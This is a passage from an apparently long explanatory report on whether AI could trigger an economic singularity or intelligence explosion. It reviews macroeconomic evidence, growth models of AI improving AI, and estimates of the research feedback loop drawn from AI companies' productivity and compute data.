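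Furman had calculated a more dramatic figure a year earlier. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reports his finding that the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in early 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation simply excluded the technology categories from growth. The newer estimate is a better guide to AI's effect because it allows for imports and how interest rates respond.

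Both estimates concern demand, meaning spending by people and companies. Furman leaves out any productivity gain from using the data centres, so his estimate of 0.3% would be about the same if nobody used them. It is evidence of a construction boom, but gives very little evidence about whether AI is making the economy more productive.

### Ford's paradox

In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), the software entrepreneur Martin Ford described how economic trouble could stop a singularity. Automating most routine jobs requires less advanced technology than a singularity does, so it would happen first. It would put many people out of work, and people without wages buy less. Falling sales would then remove companies' incentive to invest in the technology that a singularity needs. Gordon's and Nordhaus's evidence has little bearing on Good's feedback loop, but the fall in investment that Ford described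 would threaten it, because the loop depends on continued spending on computers.

Employers may have begun to cut back on office workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the group RAISE US. According to the report, the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than from layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it barely changed across the economy as a whole.

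AI is only one possible cause, and the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree. White-collar employment peaked in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch, probably too early for AI to have reorganised many offices. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau study of workers early in their careers, found that hiring in the industries most exposed to AI fell immediately after the launch. It also found some evidence that the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

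The next steps in Ford's argument have not happened. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, but the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) notes that the white-collar sectors produce over 40% of GDP and kept growing while they shed jobs. Investment has risen sharply. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. That would make it larger relative to the economy than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms.

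This is weak evidence against the paradox, since Ford had much heavier job losses in mind. But his argument also has a gap, because income that stops going to workers goes to the owners of companies, who can spend or invest it. Governments can tax some of it and pay it out again, and central banks can cut interest rates when demand falls. In Nordhaus's simulation, companies keep investing in more capital even as workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Ford's result follows only if owners hoard the money and governments do too little about it. That could happen, but automation alone does not guarantee it.

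The Council on Foreign Relations warns of a milder version, in which cautious employers cause consumers to cut back. It sees AI investment and rising share prices as the main supports for demand, and these could fail before mass unemployment arrives. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. He estimates, using his model, that if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The economy could easily absorb that, but AI laboratories that depend on this funding would have to slow down, which might delay a singularity by some years.

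### How fast organisations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than how fast AI improves. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat that delay as permanent and want to know how to make testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations.

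Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories gained little productivity from electricity until the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened. Owners had first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor, and the big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

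A rough calculation shows how much the speed of adoption matters, even when the AI is equally capable. Suppose AI makes the white-collar sectors, which make up 40% of GDP, ten times as productive, and people keep spending the same share of their income on each sector's products. Total output then rises about 2.5-fold. If organisations take twenty years to make the change, this adds 4.7 percentage points to annual growth. If they take five, it adds 20 percentage points, which is enough on its own to meet Nordhaus's definition of a singularity.

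Adoption need not take as long as it did with electricity. Companies can install software much faster than they can rebuild factories, and new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the opposing view, that superintelligence will simply remove the obstacles, to many AI executives. It could probably remove some, such as slow paperwork, but a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years. A few delays like that would not stop the rest of the economy from speeding up, so the argument from slow adoption is stronger as a case against an overnight transformation than as a case for one that takes decades.

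### What GDP would miss

One objection to all of this evidence is that GDP lags behind AI capability and might not register an intelligence explosion at all. GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so when AI systems solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, the proofs themselves added essentially nothing to it. A laboratory could likewise use its best systems to build better ones instead of selling access to them. Data from before such a process began could hardly show any sign of it.

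The objection succeeds as a defence of Good's intelligence explosion. Nordhaus's last test addresses only a related complaint, that statistics fail to count improvements in quality. He accepted that they miss some, as with mobile phones. But if computing had been improving much faster than the records show, the industries that use it should have become visibly more productive, and up to 2014 they had not. This test cannot detect improvements in a system that nobody outside the laboratory uses yet.

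The objection helps Kurzweil much less. He claims that the acceleration has been under way throughout history, so a delay of ten or twenty years cannot explain why productivity grew more slowly after 1970 than in the fifty years before. The objection also weakens the case that AI will cause an explosion in output very soon, because a longer delay would postpone that explosion.

Spending on AI appears in national accounts long before its benefits do. This spending is now 2.5% of GDP, and three doublings of that share would bring it to 20%, more than all private investment today. It therefore cannot grow faster than the economy for long unless output accelerates too. This limit would slow gains in AI capability only to the extent that they depend on ever larger budgets.

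For economic growth to rise from about 2.5% a year to 20%, the growth rate would have to double three times. The largest rise in Gordon's table of growth in output per hour, from 1.50% to 2.82%, was not quite one doubling, and it occurred between periods that lasted decades. An economic singularity within the next few years would therefore require AI to spread through the economy far faster than any earlier technology. This is a strong reason to expect a later date, though not to expect 2100 rather than 2050. Growth statistics are a poor guide to when machines might begin to improve themselves rapidly.

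## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

National accounts can't reveal a feedback loop that has not yet left the laboratory, so economists have tried to work out on paper what such a loop would do. Most of their models start from an equation that Charles Jones, later one of Bloom's co-authors, published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the general pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their useful output by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of technology makes the next doubling take about 1.3 times as much useful work.

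With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, so any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down as technology advances. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to a rising number of researchers, which came about because better technology supported a growing population. If research effort rises by 1% a year for long enough, technology ends up growing by λ/β per cent a year, where λ/β is the return to research.

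### When AI supplies the researchers

Suppose that AI can do research as well as people can, and let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA, where C is the computing power available. A laboratory that doubles either its computers or the efficiency of its software can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

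dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) traces this substitution to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who made it in 1985. If C stays fixed, the growth exponent is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ is larger than β. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if the return to research is above 1, exponential if it is exactly 1, and slower than exponential if it is below 1.

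Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, the return to research is 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency then makes useful research 1.52 times as fast, while the next doubling needs only 1.32 times as much of it, so it takes 13% less time. The doublings take 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take just under six years, and the formula gives infinite efficiency before the end of the eighth year. If β is 0.8, the return to research is 0.75. Each doubling then needs 1.74 times as much research as the last and takes 15% longer. Ten doublings take about twenty years, and growth keeps slowing.

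In the chip industry, each doubling of density took only 14% more effort than the one before, which implies a return of about 5, far above the threshold. But a better chip design adds no AI labour until someone manufactures the chips, and the equation leaves out that step.

The feedback still matters when the return is below 1. If laboratories keep adding computers at a constant percentage rate, efficiency in the second case eventually grows about three times as fast as computing power. Without the feedback from better software to more AI labour, it would grow three-quarters as fast as computing power. A critic who shows that the return is below 1 has therefore ruled out a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, but has not ruled out progress several times faster than today's.

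Because A measures efficiency, this model describes a growing number of researchers whose quality stays the same. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since laboratories could also use AI to make their systems more intelligent. The result is a lower bound only if AI can do all of the research, the assumption economists have disputed most.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

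*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, divides research into many tasks. It assumes an elasticity of substitution below 1 between the tasks, so extra work on one is a poor replacement for missing work on another. For example, a laboratory with unlimited data analysis but too few experiments would make little progress.

Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks and automation then stops. As computers become more plentiful, the automated tasks no longer limit progress, which then depends on the people doing the other half. They get more done than before because the same number of people now share fewer tasks, but this gain comes only once. As long as ideas keep getting harder to find, the long-run growth rate returns to its earlier level.

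Growth stays higher only if automation continues. In another of their cases, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so a fixed number of researchers concentrates on ever fewer tasks. Technology then grows faster than before, but at a constant percentage rate, so there is no explosion even as the share of research that AI does approaches 100%.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much difference a bottleneck makes. He considers a laboratory with a fixed budget that spends a third of it on machines and the rest on people. His main example uses an elasticity of 0.5, based on estimates from research teams in hundreds of fields. If the machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. The laboratory could stop paying for those tasks and buy 1.5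 times as much human work, and the tasks would also stop slowing down the rest, which gives another factor of 1.5. If AI improved only half of the machine tasks, because the others depend on things such as microscopes and buildings, research would go only 1.44 times as fast.

The gains are much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. The table applies Jones's formula to infinitely capable machines, for three degrees of substitution between tasks.

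| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest speed-up, no substitution | Largest speed-up, elasticity 0.5 | Largest speed-up, elasticity 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 90% | 15 | 225 | 3,375 |
| 99% | 150 | 22,500 | about 3.4 million |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely intelligent machines can't make research ten times faster until they do slightly more than half of the work people do now. If they did 90% of it, a year of research could achieve what would otherwise take more than two centuries. The result depends heavily on the elasticity, especially when little human work is left.

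Jones expects the effect to vary between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, whereas drug development and particle physics depend on experiments. AI research probably falls in between, because its experiments need a lot of computing time but no patients or particle accelerators.

Automating every human task would not remove every bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues note, as Thorstad does, that machines would still have only the harder ideas left to find. They add that physical laws make some essential inputs slow to improve. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient and face a limit set by thermodynamics. Economic growth did not accelerate in that time, which suggests that the slowly improving inputs limit growth. This is good evidence about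 the economy as a whole but weaker evidence about AI research, where computing is one of the main inputs.

They also describe how weak incentives could slow innovation. If AI performs one step of each innovation almost instantly but people must do the next, every new product soon loses its market to a newer one, so companies have little reason to pay for the human step. The argument no longer applies once machines can do both steps.

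### Several loops at once

These limits hold only if the elasticity is below 1. If it is exactly 1, a 1% rise in machine work raises total output by a fixed percentage, however plentiful machines become, and automation can cause a singularity well before all tasks are automated. Aghion and colleagues give an example of this in which AI does only half of the tasks in production and half of those in research.

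*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same assumption in a model with several research fields. In the model, AI workers help to improve AI software and computer chips, both of which let the same spending support more AI workers. AI also does some of the work in the rest of the economy, which raises output, and companies invest part of the extra output in more computers.

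Two feedback loops that would each fade out alone can produce explosive growth when they run together. Suppose a 1% rise in AI labour leads to chips that are 0.7% better. Those chips add 0.7% to AI labour, which leads to another 0.49%, and the gains keep shrinking until the total rise levels off at about 3.3%. Suppose the same 1% rise also leads to software that is 0.5% better. The software loop alone would level off at a total of 2%. With both loops running, the first 1% leads to another 1.2%, then to 1.44%, and the gains keep getting larger.

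Davidson and colleagues calculate that growth becomes explosive if AI does just 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. The threshold is this low largely because of chips. If the return to research on chips is about 5, as the industry's record implies, and AI does 13% of chip research, a 1% rise in AI labour makes chips about 0.7% better. That is roughly two-thirds of what explosive growth requires, before counting software or the rest of the economy. In their model, automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods. Growth also rises steeply near the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating another five percentage points makes growth explosive.

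Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their 13% figure rests on the assumption that no human task ever becomes a bottleneck. With an elasticity below 1, AI labour becomes less useful as it becomes more plentiful. The gains of 0.7% and 0.5% in the example would then shrink with every round, and the explosion would stall once they added up to less than 1%. Davidson and colleagues consider these bottlenecks important, but show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them. Their disagreement with the earlier chapter is therefore smaller than the 13% suggests, and is about whether AI takes over the remaining human tasks faster than those tasks start to limit everything else.

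A model that predicts a singularity may also place it far in the future. According to Davidson and colleagues, output may take many decades to reach infinity if the feedback is only just strong enough. In one illustrative calculation that leaves out bottlenecks, they assume that all software research and a small part of everything else are automated, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The same equations can thus give a date in the early 2030s or in the next century, depending on parameter values that nobody knows precisely.

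The argument about combined loops applies to companies as well as research fields. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, to compare how much a gain in AI ability helps later research with how much harder that research has become. When the number is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. Burtsev shows that the number can be above 1 for a group of laboratories even when it is below 1 for each of them, if enough of their improvements spread to the others. A measurement inside one company could therefore miss an explosion in the industry.

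### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. In the second, output reaches infinity at a finite date. They place Kurzweil's forecast in the first group and Vinge's in the second. The equation dA/dt = kA^r cannot produce the first kind, because A grows at a constant rate when r is 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when r is even slightly higher.

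Ord shows that this gap comes from the choice of formula. If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of A. A quantity that starts at 2 then squares over each period of a fixed length, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is still finite on every date. Growth like this could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the group grows, because they learn from each other's work. Ord later found that Kurzweil had preferred the same formula in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

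In equations of this type, only a rather special formula produces growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Even a slight tendency for new ideas to get harder to find could bring the growth rate back down. Ord thinks this kind of growth would matter little if the feedback were instantaneous.

### Generation time

Jones's equation treats the feedback as instantaneous, so an improvement helps with research the moment it is made. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test an improved system before that system can do any research. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

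Suppose each loop doubles an AI system's ability. In the first column of the table, every loop takes six months. In the second, the loops take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, each half as long as the last. These times add up to 12 months, so the system completes infinitely many loops in a year. The third column starts the same way, but no loop can take less than a month.

| Months | Every loop takes six months | Each loop takes half as long as the last | Half as long, but at least one month |
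|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | unbounded | 16 |
| 24 | 16 | – | 65,536 |

With the one-month floor, growth speeds up for most of the first year and then becomes exponential, with a doubling every month.

Ord proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Larger improvements can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the loops take 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on, each a year divided by the number of the loop, their lengths approach zero but their total still grows without limit. No finite improvement per loop then produces a singularity. If each loop instead takes half as long as the last, a singularity occurs even if every loop adds only the same small amount.

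Solomonoff's model from 1985 meets both conditions. He supposed that computers would take over the work of doubling their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, because the computers doing the research now run twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The intervals keep halving, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. The model assumes that a new generation of chips can go from design to production in days and eventually in seconds, but no factory could work that fast.

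A return to research above 1 can therefore make growth speed up without causing a singularity in the mathematical sense. Reaching infinity also requires generation times to fall towards zero quickly enough, which Ord considers very unlikely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that runs it. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops leave most of the system unchanged, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it is hard to think of an industrial process whose duration has approached zero.

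Burtsev finds a similar limit with a different model, in which gains feed back into research after a fixed delay. If the reproduction number is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect of a gain can double at most every six months. Adding computing power brings the process closer to this limit, but only a shorter delay raises it.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord uses the floor on generation time to describe how an intelligence explosion might unfold if each generation improves AI by the same percentage. At first people do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential, which happens only in this phase. Once generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, but at the faster pace of machines. Finally, ability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

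The type of chip, the design of neural networks, or a lack of data on skills that people rarely write down could set the ceiling below the highest possible intelligence. Two intelligence explosions could then end at very different levels, and a laboratory might start another one by finding a better design.

Ord argues against an infinite speed-up, but most of the danger would remain without one. He thinks even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because safety research and public debate might not speed up nearly as much.

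The phases also depend on what A measures, since growth that is exponential on one scale can be linear on another. The date of a true infinity depends less on the scale, because a quantity that reaches infinity on a given date has a logarithm that does so on the same date.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. An AI system that gets 90% of its tasks right makes a mistake once in ten tasks on average. At 99% it makes one in a hundred, and at 100% it never makes any. Its accuracy has risen by ten percentage points, but the average number of tasks between mistakes has gone from ten to infinity. Ord gives a similar warning about the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which expresses AI ability as the length of the tasks that a system can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the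 test, but it might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

Unlimited computing efficiency might not bring unlimited ability either. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. More efficient software would not by itself supply such answers in fields where nobody knows how to score results.

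### A slower end without a later start

The models alone rule out very little. Depending on the values put into them, they produce slowing growth, a temporary burst, or infinite output within a few years. But they show that a forecaster needs to know the return to research, how far computing power can replace human work, how quickly AI is taking over the remaining tasks, and how short the generation time can become. People can try to measure all of these, and Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

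Measurements would settle the matter only if they were well away from the thresholds. Ord adds that observing growth over a limited period can't show whether it will reach infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the feedback. For example, if ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on, it would be about 310 times higher after a year but would never become infinite. Many people would still call this growth hyperbolic.

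The start of an explosion could also be hard to see. In Burtsev's model, a reproduction number just above 1 makes very little difference at first. With his starting values and a reproduction number of 1.1, the effect of a small gain would take almost ninety years to double. Higher spending by companies can also make progress rapid while the reproduction number is below 1. It is therefore hard to tell from the pace of progress whether the feedback has become self-sustaining.

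Burtsev's simulations separate the date of human-level AI from the time it then takes to reach superintelligence. If AI gives no help with AI research, he sets the arrival of human-level AI at 24 years from now, roughly in line with expert surveys. He then increases how much AI helps. He chose the levels of help to illustrate different outcomes, so the dates are not forecasts.

| Feedback from AI to AI research | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
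|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Weak | 21 | 53 |
| Moderate | 13 | 12 |
| Strong | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Weak feedback brings human-level AI forward by less than three years but superintelligence by about 22. Evidence that the feedback is weak would therefore affect estimates of how long the later stages take much more than estimates of when human-level AI arrives.

Developers in one scenario can reach human-level AI earlier than those in another but reach superintelligence later. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, rival blocs spend heavily on AI but share little, and they reach human-level AI after 9.0 years and superintelligence after 13.4. In another, laboratories spend less but share their results, and they reach the same points after 9.8 and 12.6 years.

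A shortage of computing power can have the same effect. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as human-level AI. If the world has eight times the computing power needed for human-level AI when that AI becomes possible, hardware causes no delay. If it has only twice as much, the shortage delays superintelligence but not human-level AI. Both arrive late only if there is too little computing power for human-level AI.

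Most of the limits in these models behave like the one-month floor on generation time, which has no effect for the first ten and a half months and then prevents a singularity. Critics who point to bottlenecks or slow feedback loops may be right about how an intelligence explosion would end, but they need other evidence to show that it would begin later than forecasters expect.

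## Estimates of the feedback loop from AI companies' data

Economists have begun to put figures from AI companies into the feedback equation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was probably not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seemed to be getting stronger.

### A threshold of 15%

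They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Their test multiplies three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

return to research × response of research effort to ability × response of ability to algorithmic efficiency

The return to research is λ/β in Jones's equation. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to a 2024 estimate, efficiency tripled every year, meaning that developers could reach a given ability with a third of the computing power needed a year earlier. Staff and computing power for experiments also grew about threefold a year, so the return is about 1.

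The last number comes from comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them. Each doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 ECI points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. Their formula uses natural logarithms, so this becomes 6.5 points for each increase of one in the logarithm.

There is almost no evidence on how much a better model raises research effort, so the paper calculates how large the effect would have to be for each gain in capability to lead to another of the same size. If a model one ECI point better raises research effort by about 15%, a return of 1 means that algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more ECI point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from the first to the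 second made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

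The 9% figure is rough, partly because the engineers were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It is also an average. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the latest gains would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

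A loop that falls short of the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56, so each gain is smaller than the last, but together they add up to about 2.3 times the first. Cunningham and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but their model implies that AI's help would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In general, the multiplier is 1/(1 − product), which can be used to compare their estimate with others that look very different.

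### How fast algorithms improve

The threshold depends heavily on the estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Besides the threefold estimate, Cunningham and colleagues list newer ones of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The table shows the threshold recalculated for several rates, a calculation they did not do themselves.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per ECI point if research effort grows threefold a year | Threshold if it grows fivefold |
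|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| 3.5-fold | 13.5% | 19.8% |
| 6-fold | 9.4% | 13.8% |
| 10-fold | 7.3% | 10.8% |

The reported speed-up works out at 8.7% per point before rounding. If effort grows threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, this speed-up falls just short of the threshold when efficiency improves sixfold, reaches it at about sevenfold, and easily exceeds it at tenfold.

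The threefold estimate of algorithmic progress is probably too low for 2026. Outsiders estimate this progress by taking the rise in ability and subtracting the part that extra training compute explains, so if they overestimate the compute, they underestimate the progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of this compute had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years.

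Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Those Claude models, three years later, therefore used at most about five times as much compute. The usual estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year would give a rise of 64-fold to 125-fold. If ability rose as fast as the older figures implied but training compute rose only fivefold, algorithmic efficiency must have improved about eightfold a year. That would be enough to reverse the result if research effort still grew threefold, though the comparison is only a rough guide because it mixes two companies.

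Effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they think it is still a small part of spending. But if AI has multiplied what researchers get done, that also counts as growth in research effort, which lowers the estimated return. In the right-hand column of the table, 8.7% is too little in every row. Combining the newest figure for algorithmic progress with an old one for effort would therefore be wrong, and nobody outside the companies has both figures for the same year.

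### How much AI helps researchers

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said in October that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model is less than 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5, a real doubling of research effort between the two models would be above the threshold.

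These reports are poor evidence, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial in early 2025, the evaluation group METR randomly chose which tasks experienced programmers could use AI on. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated AI shortened tasks by 18% for people from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, though both ranges included no effect. METR thinks the true benefit could be much higher, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI may have dropped out of the experiment.

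Counting output is not much better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, inferred from the same figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which seems generous when AI writes most of it. Some of his colleagues disagree with him. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the fourfold figure is very unlikely to mean that AI is as useful as having all staff think, write and hold meetings four times as fast.

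The next table shows what different speed-ups would imply if they accompanied a 16-point rise in ECI and raised all research effort by the same factor. The return to research stays at 1.

| Speed-up over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Product | Eventual pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 0.14 | 1.2 times as fast |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 0.28 | 1.4 times as fast |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 0.56 | 2.3 times as fast |
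| 12-fold | 15.5% | 1.01 | keeps accelerating |

Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which correspond to the first two rows. Anthropic's October figure does not belong in the last row, because the model behind it is presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Even if the estimated speed-up for staff is accurate, research effort rises by less, because research also needs computers. By one estimate, researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI speeds up only the researchers' work, a fourfold speed-up raises research effort by about 60%, and the product drops from 0.56 to 0.19.

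### Why sceptics find a weaker loop

The writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas on Cunningham and colleagues' figures it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger. Part of the difference comes from their assumption of a fourfold speed-up. They think this is very likely an overestimate, but used it to show that the loop would fall short even if it were true. The loop would have to be about seven times stronger with a 1.4-fold speed-up, or about five times stronger with a fourfold speed-up that applies only to staff, and both figures are within Naam's range.

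Naam also cites OpenAI data on how often its models complete research tasks without human help. The models succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes, and the July figure was similar to the average for January through July. On METR's coding tests, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours.

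This is good evidence that AI cannot yet do research on its own. If each step succeeds 86% of the time and failures are independent, a model has only a 22% chance of getting through ten steps in a row. But a researcher who quickly spots the failures could still save a lot of time. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development and takes part in more than 90%. Naam points out that the company's chart shows no tasks that Claude completes autonomously. The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much this help adds to research effort, which autonomy alone does not measure.

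The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas studied the cost of progress instead. According to a summary by Noahpinion, the blog that published Naam's essay, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit has required more research spending than the one before. They also fitted an economic model, which suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Costs rise partly because of the ECI scale itself. Each further point takes about 17% more effective compute than the last, so it is more expensive unless chips and algorithms improve at least that fast. The return to research already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and it can be above 1 even when each new idea takes more work than the last, as it was for computer chips. Garicano and Imas's findings make an explosion less likely than if ideas always stayed equally easy to find, but they are compatible with a product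 above or below 1.

### Experiments and training runs

If AI researchers had to wait for computers to run their experiments, adding more researchers would achieve little. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also worked on the September paper, tried to measure this constraint in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the mix of staff and computing power changed as computing got cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to cheaper computing by shifting strongly towards it, computing power and staff are probably good substitutes.

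The two versions of the model give conflicting results. In the basic version, staff and computing power replace each other easily, so a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computers. The other version accounts for experiments on the largest models becoming more expensive as those models grow. Staff and computing power then appear to be complements, and extra researchers soon lack the computing power to run experiments. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can test ideas on small models, and data from four companies were not enough to determine that.

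*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) suggests that small models may be a poor substitute. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort grew threefold a year in both cases, the threshold would be about 18% per ECI point at the large scale and 42% at the small one.

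Some apparent improvements in software may therefore work only on bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only up to the size of the training run. A company that stopped buying computers would then stop making progress, however good its algorithms became. They also suggest that the pattern may have arisen because companies expected ever larger computers and had little reason to look for algorithms that worked well on small ones. Companies might find such algorithms if they had to. Academic laboratories already look for them to some extent, but nobody knows how much progress a leading company could make by doing the same.

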